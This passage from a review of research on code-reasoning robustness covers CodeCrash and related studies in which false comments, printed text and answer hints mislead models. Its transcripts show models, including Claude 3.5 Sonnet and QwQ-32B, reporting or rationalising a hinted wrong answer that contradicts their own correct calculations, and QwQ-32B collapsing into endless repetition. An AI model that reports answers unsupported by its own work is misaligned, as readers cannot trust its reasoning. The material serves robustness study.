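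Across many such outputs, the altered descriptions made plans longer, changed their approach or removed steps. Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's uncertainty early in its output, measured from its token probabilities, could predict failure. It was a weak predictor, scoring 0.55 to 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

These results don't conflict with CodeCrash, because they come from a different task and from edits to descriptions instead of code. But they make it risky to assume that the large gains in output prediction will carry over to tasks where a model can't work out each step exactly.

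### Reasoning models and the price of a false hint

Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models from early 2025: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. They ran o3-mini at low and high effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons before answering. The table gives accuracy, with average tokens per problem in brackets.

| Model | Problem set | Original | Misleading comments | False answer hints |
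|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | CRUXEval | 97.6% (213) | 93.4% (244) | 86.7% (366) |
| o3-mini, low effort | LiveCodeBench | 99.0% (240) | 86.6% (265) | 79.3% (330) |
| o3-mini, high effort | CRUXEval | 98.1% (1,311) | 94.6% (2,182) | 85.0% (3,108) |
| o3-mini, high effort | LiveCodeBench | 100.0% (1,084) | 94.4% (2,136) | 71.6% (3,767) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | CRUXEval | 95.4% (922) | 92.0% (1,424) | 93.1% (2,216) |
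| DeepSeek-R1 | LiveCodeBench | 99.8% (906) | 97.1% (1,512) | 99.2% (2,597) |
| QwQ-32B | CRUXEval | 93.3% (1,391) | 90.1% (1,814) | 92.5% (2,657) |
| QwQ-32B | LiveCodeBench | 99.0% (1,518) | 94.4% (1,669) | 97.9% (3,713) |

The CRUXEval scores slightly understate what R1 and QwQ could do. When a function returned an empty string, the models sometimes left the answer blank instead of writing a pair of quotation marks, and Lam and colleagues counted these blanks as errors.

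Structural changes, which are not in the table, hardly affected these models' accuracy. The combined edits lowered it by at most 1.8 points, compared with an average of 14 points for models answering directly. The models used 1.5 to 2.4 times as many tokens, as expected with longer programs.

A false hint adds only one short comment to a program, but it raised token use to between 1.4 and 3.5 times the original level. Both extremes came from o3-mini on LiveCodeBench, the lower at low effort and the higher at high effort. The added comment is too short to account for most of the extra tokens, which presumably went to checking the answer against the hint. A few very long outputs don't explain the increase either. QwQ wrote more than 32,000 tokens on four LiveCodeBench problems with hints, but without those four runs its average would still be about 3,470 tokens, more than twice its average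 without hints.

The hints hurt R1 and QwQ almost entirely by making them use more tokens. With hints, R1 used nearly three times as many tokens on LiveCodeBench but got only three more problems wrong. Neither model's accuracy fell by more than 2.3 points with hints on either set. The generic comments lowered both models' accuracy more than the hints did, but added fewer tokens.

DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, so the two are useful to compare. On LiveCodeBench with misleading comments, V3 scored 39.7% when it answered directly and 70.2% when it wrote out its steps, while R1 scored 97.1%. Prompting V3 for steps therefore made up about half the difference between its direct score and R1's. The rest presumably comes from R1's training, which taught it to reason at much greater length and check its own work.

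Print statements lowered the reasoning models' accuracy by at most 3.6 points, although they were the most harmful edit for models prompted to write out their steps. Lam and colleagues suggest that reasoning models correctly ignore printed text but still tend to treat comments as authoritative.

### When more effort produced fewer right answers

Only o3-mini lost much accuracy to hints, and on LiveCodeBench it lost more when it reasoned for longer. The drop was 19.6 points at low effort and 28.4 at high effort, while the average number of tokens rose from 330 to 3,767. With misleading comments, the drop shrank from 12.3 points at low effort to 5.6 at high effort. At high effort, o3-mini got 37 more problems right than at low effort with the comments, but 37 fewer with the hints.

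On the original programs, o3-mini used four to six times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort but gained only about one point of accuracy or less, because it already solved nearly everything at low effort. The extra reasoning was more useful when the programs contained generic comments. On LiveCodeBench, these comments made o3-mini write only about 10% more at low effort, but almost twice as much at high effort.

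The striking result for hints comes from a single run per problem. On CRUXEval, the two settings differed by 14 problems out of 800, which could easily be chance. The gap on LiveCodeBench is harder to attribute to chance, but many of its problems share a LeetCode task with others, so a few tasks could account for much of the gap.

A limit on output length also complicates the comparison. Lam and colleagues allowed o3-mini 20,000 tokens per problem. At low effort, no run with hints used more than 4,864 tokens, so truncation can't explain that loss. At high effort, the longest runs on both problem sets reached the limit, and a run cut off mid-reasoning gives no answer.

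At high effort, the average of 3,767 tokens over 479 problems comes to about 1.8 million tokens, so at most 90 runs could have reached the 20,000-token limit. At least 46 of the 136 wrong answers therefore came from runs that finished. But high effort produced only 37 more wrong answers than low effort, and 37 truncated runs would fit easily within the token total. Truncation may therefore explain why high effort did worse than low effort, but not why both did badly. A count of the runs that reached the limit would show whether it explains the difference.

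OpenAI doesn't reveal o3-mini's full reasoning, so researchers can't see whether the model found the right answer and then abandoned it. But they can compare its wrong final answers with the hints. If most of them match, o3-mini was adopting the suggested value, whereas if the answers are scattered or missing, its reasoning was breaking down.

The comparison with GPT-4o suggests that the amount of reasoning matters less than how the model uses it. GPT-4o, an older model with no built-in reasoning, scored 94.8% on the same hinted programs when it wrote out its steps, far above o3-mini at either setting. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B also beat o3-mini. All three had a prompt to execute the program step by step, while o3-mini had the direct prompt. An explicit instruction to execute the code might have kept o3-mini from following the hints.

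### Later reasoning models

More recent models have done much better than o3-mini, R1 and QwQ. In the *TREAT* tests by Gao and colleagues, the seven models with internal reasoning lost an average of 4.6% of their accuracy across the four kinds of change, compared with 21.5% for the nine that answered directly. None of the seven lost more than 8.4% to hints, which suggests that o3-mini's large losses were not typical of reasoning models.

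Those two groups contain different models. Spiess and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing several small models alongside versions that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by R1. This training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the original CRUXEval programs from 37.9% to 66.1%, but did much less for its robustness. Rewriting the programs lowered the ordinary version's score by 3.3 points and the reasoning version's by 4.5, while renaming variables lowered them by 3.3 and 4.9. As a share of each version's original score, the reasoning version's losses were only slightly smaller.

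Nvidia's Nemotron 14B, which was trained to reason about code, scored 20 points higher than Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the original programs but lost more accuracy when they were rewritten (10.8 points, compared with 3.2). None of these programs contained misleading comments or hints, so the results cover only structural edits and renaming. They suggest that learning to reason at length makes small models much more accurate but not much less sensitive to how the code is written.

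The amount of reasoning may also explain why GPT-5.2 did worse than the smaller GPT-5 Nano in the same study. GPT-5.2 usually scored 75% to 80% on CRUXEval, close to the 71% that the best models in CodeCrash reached when answering directly, while GPT-5 Nano's 97% on the original programs is in the range of the reasoning models. If the default settings that Spiess and colleagues used gave GPT-5.2 little or no internal reasoning, the gap may reflect that difference in reasoning rather than the models' abilities. Running both models at several levels of reasoning effort would show whether this is the reason.

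Accuracy is becoming a poor measure of how false text affects the strongest models, because they answer nearly every question correctly with or without it. R1's results with false hints show that a model can maintain its accuracy while using many more tokens per answer. GPT-5's accuracy also held steady in *TREAT*, but its token use may or may not have risen similarly.

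## What reasoning transcripts show, from distraction to collapse

We need to read the steps a model wrote to see where its reasoning goes wrong, because scores and token counts don't show this. Lam and colleagues describe four wrong output predictions in detail, one each for the combined structural changes, misleading comments, misleading print statements and false answer hints. They picked these cases as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how common each kind of failure is.

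### A working line mistaken for dead code

The program given to DeepSeek-V3 comes from CRUXEval. The original function adds the characters of a string to a variable one at a time and returns the last position where the variable's contents occur in the string. For 'papeluchis', the variable holds 'p' after one step. The last 'p' is at position 2, counting from 0, so the function returns 2.

The edited version has placeholder names, a roundabout condition and a good deal of dead code. With most of the dead code left out, the start of the main loop reads:

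```python
    for Var_3 in Var_1:
        for Var_3 in range(0):
            Var_4 = Var_1
        Var_6 = Var_6 + Var_3
```

The inner loop has an empty range, so it never assigns anything to `Var_4`. The last line, which collects the characters, is indented less and belongs to the outer loop, so it does run.

DeepSeek-V3 correctly dismissed a branch under `if False`, the empty loop and a function that nothing calls. But it then treated the last line as part of the empty loop and concluded that `Var_6` stayed empty. It also made a mistake that Lam and colleagues don't mention. It took the last position where an empty string occurs in the text to be 0, but Python gives the text's length, here 10. Its answer of 0 would therefore have been wrong even if `Var_6` had stayed empty.

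The model identified the dead code correctly but then mistook working code for dead code. In the full program, eight dead lines separate the start of the outer loop from a line that originally came straight after it, and both loops use the name `Var_3`. Either could have made the nesting harder to follow. Dead code can evidently harm a model's reasoning even when the model recognises it, by making the code around it harder to read.

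### False sentences accepted as facts

GPT-4o's program, also from CRUXEval, collects the contents of three tuples as the keys of a dictionary:

```python
def f(a, b, c):
    result = {}
    for d in (a, b, c):
        result.update(dict.fromkeys(d))
    return result
```

The correct result is `{1: None, 2: None}`. In the edited version, a comment beside the update says it has no effect on the dictionary, and another says the function always returns an empty dictionary. According to Lam and colleagues, GPT-4o executed the code correctly, then contradicted itself by treating the update as if it had no effect.

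GPT-4o never mentions the comments in its steps, and Lam and colleagues infer that the comments influenced it implicitly. That's likely, because the error matches the comment. But a model that lost track of the update would make the same error, so this case alone doesn't show which was the cause.

Qwen2.5-72B left a clearer trail. Its program counts how often each character occurs in a text, after moving the letters a to e one place along the alphabet. A condensed version, with only the last of its misleading print statements, looks like this:

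```python
def f(text):
    shift = dict(zip('abcde', 'bcdef'))
    occ = {}
    for ch in text:
        name = shift.get(ch, ch)
        occ[name] = occ.get(name, 0) + 1
    print('The return statement ... outputs an empty list.')
    return list(occ.values())
```

The input 'URW rNB' has seven different characters, including the space, so the function returns a list of seven 1s.

Qwen2.5-72B first correctly noted that the function prints the false sentence. In its next step, it treated the sentence as a fact about the program, writing that the function returns an empty list "since the return statement is independent of any variables". It then counted all seven characters correctly and wrote out the full dictionary, but repeated the false claim and answered with an empty list.

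Qwen2.5-72B reached the wrong conclusion before it did the count, and didn't change it after counting correctly. It had written down everything it needed for the right answer but still followed the printed sentence. Lam and colleagues instead describe this as correct reasoning that went wrong at the end.

### A computed 4 reported as 3

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's program comes from LiveCodeBench. It finds the longest run of neighbouring numbers that goes up by 1, down by 1, up by 1 and so on. Slightly condensed, with its false hint, it reads:

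```python
def alternatingSubarray(nums):
    ans = -1
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        delta = 1
        for j in range(i + 1, len(nums)):
            if nums[j] != nums[j - 1] + delta:
                break
            ans = max(ans, j - i + 1)
            delta = -delta
    return ans  # The return value is 3
```

For the list [2, 3, 4, 3, 4], the longest such run is 3, 4, 3, 4, so the function returns 4.

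Given a program with a hint, Claude traced the loops correctly and raised `ans` from 2 to 3 and then to 4. It wrote that the remaining passes couldn't find a longer run, but on the next line it gave the final value of `ans` as 3. Without the hint, it wrote out the same computations for the same program and answered 4.

This comparison makes Claude's case the best evidence of the four that false text changed an answer. But it covers only one run of each version, and 3 was also the value of `ans` one update earlier, so Claude might have copied an old value. Changing the hint to 5 would help separate the two explanations, because an answer of 5 would almost certainly have come from the comment. The wider results suggest that the hint was responsible. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote out its steps, false hints lowered its accuracy on LiveCodeBench by 9.6 points, a net loss of 46 problems.

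### Distraction and rationalisation

In their conference slides, Lam and colleagues distinguish distraction, where misleading text draws the model's written reasoning away from what the code does, from rationalisation, where the model generates reasons why the hinted answer must be right. In one transcript from Qwen2.5-72B, they label two passages as distracted and a third as rationalising the hint.

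The difference matters when checking a model's work. Claude's steps lead to 4, so a reader can see that the reported 3 doesn't follow from them. When a model rationalises an answer, its steps seem to support it, so the reader has to trace the program independently to find the fault.

The four cases don't all fit this division, and none is a clear case of rationalisation. Qwen2.5-72B's use of the printed sentence is clearly distraction, and GPT-4o's error probably is too. DeepSeek-V3's program contained no false statements, so the model's error counts as distraction only if the term also covers confusion caused by dead code. Claude reported the hinted number, 3, without losing track of the code or arguing for that answer. Lam and colleagues have another term for this, "reasoning override".

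The published abstract attributes the 13.8% average drop in performance, measured when models write out their reasoning steps, to distractibility and rationalisation. A few chosen transcripts can't support so general a claim. More than half of that average comes from the combined structural changes, which don't hint at an answer for the model to rationalise. Researchers could estimate how much each failure contributes by drawing a random sample of wrong answers and having several people label them without knowing which model wrote them.

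Such labels would still describe only the text. A transcript can show where the written reasoning changes course, as it does in Claude's last line, but not what caused the change inside the model. A comment stays in the model's input throughout the reasoning, so it can affect any step without being mentioned. A model may also discuss a comment that has no effect on its answer.

Evidence about causes must come from changing the input or examining the model's internal states, as Abdelsalam and colleagues did with activation patching. *From Brewing to Resolution* applies probes to successive model layers as the models reason about code. The probes could recover the answer many layers before the models could decode it. After that point, the runs ended in four different ways, only one of which the study classes as "resolved". Models with similar accuracy can therefore fail in different ways, and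 transcripts don't show these differences because they arise within the computation of a single step.

### Why `minimumSum` returns −1

The most dramatic transcript comes from QwQ-32B, the reasoning model that usually withstood false hints at the price of much longer reasoning. The program, from LiveCodeBench, looks for three numbers in a list, in order, whose middle number is larger than the other two. It returns the smallest sum of any such three, or −1 if there are none. The original works out the smallest numbers to the right in a separate loop, but this shorter version gives the same result:

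```python
from math import inf

def minimumSum(nums):
    best = inf
    for i in range(1, len(nums) - 1):
        left = min(nums[:i])
        right = min(nums[i + 1:])
        if left < nums[i] > right:
            best = min(best, left + nums[i] + right)
    return best if best < inf else -1  # The return value is 12
```

The input is [6, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5]. For each possible middle number, `left` is the smallest number before it and `right` the smallest after it:

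| `i` | `left` | `nums[i]` | `right` | Larger than `left`? | Larger than `right`? | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 | No | Yes | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | No | Yes | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | No | No | 11 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Yes | No | 12 |

No row passes both tests, so `best` never changes and the function returns −1. This is also clear without tracing the loop, since the list falls to 3 and then rises, leaving no number with a smaller one on each side.

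The hinted value of 12 is wrong but plausible. If the program tested only whether the middle number is larger than `left`, the last row would pass and the function would return 12. If it tested only against `right`, the first two rows would pass and the smaller sum would again be 12. The last three numbers in the list, 3, 4 and 5, also add up to 12. Someone who suspected a mistake in their own trace could easily find a calculation that seemed to confirm the hint.

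### From a correct answer to 12,000 repetitions

Lam and colleagues divided QwQ's reasoning on this problem into six stages by hand:

1. QwQ executed both loops step by step, with occasional checks, and correctly predicted −1.
2. It ran through the second loop again to verify the result and got −1 again. It had not yet mentioned the hint.
3. It noticed the comment giving 12 as the return value and began to doubt its work. It repeated the execution several times and got −1 each time.
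4. It examined the condition in the `if` statement more closely, in case it had misunderstood the double comparison. The answer was still −1.
5. It started from the hint instead of the code and searched through combinations of the three terms for a sum of 12. It found 3, 4 and 5 in the input and kept arguing that the output should be 12.
6. It wrote "I'm confused" and then repeated "Hmm" more than 12,000 times, until the run was cut off without an answer.

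The fifth stage is a much clearer case of rationalisation than the four earlier transcripts. QwQ was looking for a way to make the program return 12 instead of working out what it returns. A sum of 12 exists, but the program never accepts it, as QwQ had already established several times.

The run was more than 32,000 tokens long, and the final repetition made up at least a third of it. QwQ's longest run on any original LiveCodeBench problem was 9,206 tokens. The hint may have influenced the first two stages without appearing in them, but both look like ordinary, careful reasoning, and an answer given at the end of either would have been correct.

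Lam and colleagues call this failure reasoning collapse. QwQ collapsed on 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench problems with false hints (0.8%) and never on CRUXEval, where its longest hinted run was 18,759 tokens. DeepSeek-R1's longest on either set was 16,021 tokens. The published abstract accordingly reports the collapse only in extreme cases with QwQ.

With only four cases and one run per problem, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%. The range is wider if some of the four problems share a function.

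The collapses were rare, but they may explain most of the accuracy that QwQ lost to hints on LiveCodeBench. QwQ solved 474 of the original problems and 469 of the hinted ones, a net loss of five. It collapsed on four hinted problems, and if it solved the original versions of all four, the collapses account for four of the five.

In their slides, Lam and colleagues call the collapse "not unique and not a low-level glitch" and explain it as a form of cognitive dissonance. The four cases show that it wasn't unique. The claim that it wasn't a low-level glitch rests mainly on the long, coherent argument about the hint that came before the repetition. That argument makes it likely that the hint set off the trouble in this run. It doesn't show why QwQ repeated one word instead of giving a wrong answer or stopping, and the stages alone can't rule out a simpler fault in how the model generates text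 once it starts to repeat itself.

### The growth of doubt words

Lam and colleagues also tried to measure QwQ's loss of confidence before it collapsed. They counted words such as "hmm", "wait", "but", "perhaps" and "mistake" in the `minimumSum` run and plotted the running total. A quadratic curve accounted for 99.91% of the variation in that total (R² = 0.9991). They conclude that confusion compounded as the reasoning went on.

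Suppose that after *t* tokens the total number of doubt words is

*C*(*t*) = *at*² + *bt* + *c*.

New doubt words appear at a rate equal to the slope of this curve, 2*at* + *b*, which rises linearly. If *b* is zero, the second half of the text contains three times as many doubt words as the first. This increase is marked, but it isn't compounding in the usual sense, in which each expression of doubt would make further doubt proportionally more likely and the total would grow exponentially.

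The high R² is also much weaker evidence than it looks. A running total never falls, and each point includes everything counted before it, so small irregularities hardly show and many different patterns resemble a quadratic. Suppose doubt words appeared at a constant rate for the first half of a run, then at a constant rate 50% higher for the second half. Confusion wouldn't be building up gradually, yet a quadratic fitted to the running total would have an R² of about 0.9994, slightly higher than the reported figure. Even if the rate doubled at the halfway point, R² would be about 0.998.

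Reasoning models often write "wait" or "but" when they begin a routine check, so a rising count of these words may partly reflect more checking rather than less confidence. The two would be hard to tell apart in QwQ's third and fourth stages, which consist largely of repeated execution.

Counting the doubt words in each thousand tokens would be more informative than the running total, because it would show whether the rate rose gradually or jumped when the hint first came up in QwQ's reasoning. The curve also covers only one run. Plotting the same rate for the other three collapses, and for long runs in which QwQ recovered and answered correctly, would show whether rising doubt is a sign of coming collapse or is normal in long reasoning.

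## Why checking again can make an answer worse

In CodeCrash, false answer hints mostly cost DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B extra tokens, while o3-mini lost accuracy and four of QwQ's runs collapsed.

Lam and colleagues attribute QwQ's collapses to cognitive dissonance, the psychological term for the strain of holding two contradictory beliefs. On this account, QwQ argues for the hint's answer, which is 12 in the `minimumSum` example, but also keeps the −1 from its own trace of the code. It can't reconcile the two, so it goes on checking until its reasoning breaks down. Researchers can test this explanation without relying on the psychology. If it is right, a collapse needs two sources that disagree, and removing either one should prevent it.

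Other explanations don't depend on a conflict of this kind. Reasoning models may have learned to recheck out of habit, without learning when to stop. If so, they should also recheck easy problems that contain nothing false. Collapses may also happen because language models can get stuck repeating a phrase, whatever the subject. In that case, they should depend on how researchers sample a model's output. A model may also treat the comment as a specification, a statement of what the code is supposed to do. A programmer who reads "The return value is 12" beside code that seems to return −1 has good reason to look again, because either the code has a bug or the programmer has misread it.

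These explanations are compatible. A model could start rechecking because it reads a comment as a specification, continue out of habit, and then get stuck in a repetition loop that prevents it from finishing.

### An illustration with two probabilities

A short calculation shows how rechecking can lower accuracy even when each check is fairly reliable. The numbers are an illustration and don't come from any experiment. Suppose that each recheck turns a right answer wrong with probability *a*, and a wrong answer right with probability *b*. If *p*ₙ is the probability that the answer is right after *n* rechecks, then

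*p*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *a*)*p*ₙ + *b*(1 − *p*ₙ).

Accuracy settles at the point where the right answers lost, *ap*, balance the wrong answers mended, *b*(1 − *p*). This happens at *p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*), whatever the starting accuracy. Here is what happens to a model that starts at 98% when *b* is 0.3:

| Rechecks | Accuracy if *a* = 0.01 (%) | Accuracy if *a* = 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| 1 | 97.6 | 88.8 |
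| 2 | 97.4 | 83.3 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 80.0 |
| Limit | 96.8 | 75.0 |

When *a* is 0.1, a check makes one in ten right answers wrong and corrects three in ten wrong ones. If a model starts at 98% accuracy, 980 of every 1,000 answers are right and 20 are wrong, so a check makes about 98 right answers wrong and corrects only about 6.

Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability *p*, and a recheck changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability *a* and corrects a wrong answer with probability *b*. The recheck raises accuracy only if *a*/*b* is smaller than (1 − *p*)/*p*. If *b* is 0.3, *a* must be below 0.2 for a model that is right 60% of the time, and below about 0.006 for one that is right 98% of the time. Rechecking with the same *a* and *b* can therefore make a weak model more accurate but a strong model less accurate.

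This describes o3-mini's results with hints fairly well. A false hint gives the model a wrong answer to switch to at every recheck, which should raise *a*, and high effort presumably means more rechecks. On LiveCodeBench, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 79.3% at low effort to 71.6% at high effort. For repeated checks to lower accuracy that far, *a* would have to be at least 0.4 times *b*. Generic misleading comments don't supply a plausible alternative answer, so *a* should stay lower, and with those comments extra effort raised o3-mini's accuracy.

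The fit is weak evidence, though, because *a* and *b* can vary for each kind of edit, so the calculation could match almost any pair of scores at low and high effort. Runs cut off at the token limit could also explain why high effort did worse with hints.

For R1 and QwQ, the main effect was that they used more tokens, which the calculation leaves out. Their accuracy barely moved, so *a* must have been close to zero, as one would expect if retracing a short loop gives the same result each time. The calculation can partly account for the extra tokens if we add a third probability, *s*, that the model stops after any given check. The average number of checks is then 1/*s*. If a hint lowered *s* from 0.5 to 0.2, the average would rise from 2 checks to 5, and with *a* at zero no right answer would be lost.

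A constant chance of stopping, *s*, still can't explain the collapses, because it would make very long runs much rarer than they were. QwQ averaged 3,713 tokens on the hinted LiveCodeBench problems. With that average and a constant *s*, roughly one run in 5,500 would pass 32,000 tokens, but about one in 120 did. Either QwQ became less likely to stop as a run went on, or it was unusually unlikely to stop on a few problems.

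### Rechecking as a habit

DeepSeek-R1 rechecks its work even when nothing in the problem is false. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) report this as a central finding in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. They read R1's reasoning on several kinds of task, identified its usual stages, and had GPT-4o label 400 examples, which they checked by hand. R1 typically restates the problem, works through to a first answer, and then reconsiders that answer in one or more cycles. The early cycles often try a new approach, but later ones mostly repeat earlier reasoning, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination.

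One example is a school problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. R1 soon got the right answer, 3. It then checked whether "half that much" might refer to something other than the blue fibre, reread the question, checked whether the phrase could mean half of the total, and returned to 3. This is good evidence that R1 rechecks out of habit, since neither a hint nor a contradiction prompted the extra checks.

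R1 can also create a contradiction for itself. Marjanović and colleagues give an example in which R1 calculates how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. R1 first found 720, which is correct. It then tried fixing Pierre's seat with Rosa and Thomas on either side of him, which gave 240 because it left out the arrangements with Pierre at either end of the trio. R1 still hadn't resolved which answer was correct in its thirteenth cycle, and in its twentieth it produced a third answer, 480. This conflict resembles the one between QwQ's reasoning and the comment, except that all the conflicting answers came from R1's own calculations. So a conflict may well prolong reasoning, as Lam and colleagues propose, but it doesn't have to involve a hint.

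Past a certain length, longer reasoning also went with more mistakes. Marjanović and colleagues had R1 answer each of 30 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for school students, 50 times, and grouped the answers to each problem by length. Across all the problems, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. The same pattern appeared when R1 multiplied numbers of 7 to 11 digits.

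They suggest two causes. R1 may take a wrong path early and keep trying without success, or it may find the right answer and then wrongly reject it while checking. Checking makes the answer worse only in the second case. They found an example of each, but the lengths of the answers don't show which is more common, because an answer that goes wrong early will also tend to be long. Comparing answers to the same problem rules out differences in difficulty, but the wrong answers could still be longer for either reason.

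In a separate test, Marjanović and colleagues stopped R1's reasoning at various token limits and made it answer immediately. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, R1 used an average of 1,388 tokens without a limit. They could remove nearly half of these with little loss of accuracy, so R1 often had its answer well before it stopped. Accuracy didn't improve, as it should have if later checks had regularly turned right answers into wrong ones. At least on easy problems, R1's rechecking seems to waste tokens more than it causes errors.

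DeepSeek-R1's response to false information depends on what else the prompt contains. Marjanović and colleagues gave it 100 factual questions, each with a passage containing a false answer. R1 gave the false answer 78% of the time, as often as DeepSeek-V3, which has no built-in reasoning. One passage put the Arctic Circle at Oslo. R1's reasoning included the fact that Oslo is much too far south, but it still gave the passage's answer.

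These false passages barely lengthened R1's reasoning, from 199 tokens with correct passages to 219, whereas false hints in CodeCrash more than doubled its token use. This is probably because the passage was the only evidence in the prompt, while a program contains code that contradicts the false comment. When the passage was irrelevant and offered no answer, R1 wrote far more, 1,311 tokens on average, and almost always declined to answer. R1 seems to reason longest when nothing in the prompt settles the question, which fits a habit of checking without a good rule for when to stop. It also tended to follow the false passages, which fits the specification explanation, since it treated the supplied text as something its answer had to agree with.

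### Loops without a false hint

Reasoning models also get stuck repeating themselves on ordinary mathematics problems. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token; at zero, the model always chooses the most likely one. They counted an answer as looping if the same sequence of 30 consecutive units of text (a 30-gram) appeared at least 20 times.

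All the models looped at low temperatures, and they looped less at higher ones. At temperature zero, QwQ looped in 4% of its answers, while OpenThinker3-1.5B, a much smaller model trained on QwQ's reasoning, looped in 30%. Most models looped more often on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. None of these problems contained a misleading comment, so models can loop without a contradictory hint.

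This matters for CodeCrash because Lam and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2 and mention no other setting for QwQ. Pipis and colleagues note that QwQ's developers recommend a temperature high enough to avoid looping, so the low setting may have made the four collapses more likely.

But temperature can't be the whole explanation. Lam and colleagues ran QwQ on five versions each of LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval, and all four collapses happened on the hinted version of LiveCodeBench. No run on the other versions of LiveCodeBench, or on any version of CRUXEval, passed 18,759 tokens. If the runs were independent and all five versions of LiveCodeBench were equally likely to cause a collapse, the chance of all four happening on the hinted version would be 1 in 625. The hint almost certainly helped cause the collapses, though perhaps only by making these problems harder to finish. Running the four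 problems at several temperatures, with and without the hint, would show how much each factor contributes.

Pipis and colleagues argue that loops arise because a model has imperfectly learned the reasoning in its training data. Suppose that at some point in a problem, 70% of the training examples continue with the correct next step and 30% go back to an earlier one. If the model can't distinguish the correct step from four others, it will split the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most likely single action, so at a temperature of zero the model will go back every time, although most of its training examples moved forward. More generally, if going back has probability *q* and the model can't distinguish *n* ways forward, each of these has probability (1 − *q*)/*n*, so a larger *n* makes going back more likely relative to any one of them.

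They tested this on small models trained to find a path through a simple graph with five branches. At a temperature of zero, a model trained this way reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, below the 20% expected from choosing a branch at random. It often moved back and forth between the starting point and the branching point.

Something similar may have happened with QwQ. Running the loop in `minimumSum` again was easier than deciding what to do about a comment that contradicted the result, since nothing in the program explains the contradiction. Repeating the trace would then be the most likely next step. This is only an analogy, because nobody has measured the probabilities QwQ gave to its possible next steps at that point.

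A further experiment suggests that rechecks are less independent than the two-probability calculation assumes. Pipis and colleagues trained models on examples that chose each of the five branches equally often. The models still developed slight preferences, and in about 80% of cases a model ranked the same branch first on two consecutive visits.

OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on a divisibility problem. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the mistake several times. If errors repeat like this, *b* will be smaller on later checks than on the first, and extra checking will correct few wrong answers. Right answers can also persist, as QwQ's −1 did.

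Pipis and colleagues found that a model's confidence in continuing a repeated passage grows as the passage repeats. They reproduced this effect in a small model by making only one in a thousand training examples a pure loop. This self-reinforcement is the best available explanation for the final stage of QwQ's collapse, when it repeated "Hmm" thousands of times. By then, the text it had already produced would have been enough to keep the loop going, whatever had started it. Self-reinforcement would also explain why very long runs were more common than they would be if the chance of stopping were constant.

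A higher temperature can get a model out of a loop without correcting the faulty probabilities that caused it. In one version of the graph task, a model at a temperature of 1 took an average of 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a model that had learned the training data perfectly. Pipis and colleagues later retrained some of their small models after learning of an error in the original training, and their main conclusions held.

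### Altered results in earlier reasoning

Altering the reasoning a model is given provides more direct evidence of what makes it abandon a correct calculation. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, had R1 solve arithmetic and word problems, then changed one or more digits in the results at the ends of its calculations, leaving the earlier steps intact. They gave each problem and the altered text to several reasoning models, labelling the text as the model's previous thought. Every model could solve the problems unaided.

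In one example, R1 had correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 and got 159,973,388,714,262. Cui and colleagues changed the 388 in this answer to 389. When R1 tried again, it reached the correct final addition, 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082, but gave the altered number as the total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a similar error in CodeCrash, where correct steps led to 4 but the model reported the hinted 3.

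Cui and colleagues call this failure "Compromising Thought" and measure it by comparing the digits they changed with those the model adopted. If they changed *D* digits and the model adopted *C* of them, its score is

*r* = *D*/(2*D* − *C*).

A score of 0.5 means that the model rejected every altered digit, and 1 means that it adopted them all. A model that made further digit errors scored 2. For the word problems, they changed one digit in each and tested three ways of helping the models resist:

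| Model | No warning | Told the earlier text may be wrong | Told it is wrong | Made to begin by rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Doubao | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

These averages are very uncertain because there were only six word problems. One to three answers could account for o3-mini's rise from 0.50 to 0.75. Kimi and Doubao still adopted the false digits after an explicit statement that the earlier reasoning was wrong. Making a model begin its answer by rejecting that reasoning worked best on the word problems. It was less reliable for multiplication, where R1's average score rose from 0.75 to 1.08.

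In CodeCrash, R1 withstood false hints and o3-mini often didn't, but in this study R1 followed the altered results and o3-mini resisted them when it had no warning. A model's resistance to false answers evidently isn't fixed, and may depend on whether the answer appears in a program or in supposed earlier reasoning. The reasoning was also in R1's own style, which may have made R1 more likely to accept it, although Kimi and Doubao accepted it too.

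These results give some support to the two-probability calculation, because they show that a model can lose a right answer when it works through a problem again. They fit the dissonance explanation less well, because in the multiplication example R1 wrote down a total that didn't match its own sum, without reasoning at length about the contradiction. R1 also adopted the false number even though the number wasn't a specification, so a model can take a wrong result from a comment without reading the comment as a requirement.

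The researchers altered the digits themselves, so the experiment can't show how often models introduce such errors when they recheck unaided. After reading altered reasoning for some word problems, R1 stopped reasoning completely and gave no answer, whereas QwQ had failed to answer because it repeated itself endlessly.

### Sentences inserted into a model's reasoning

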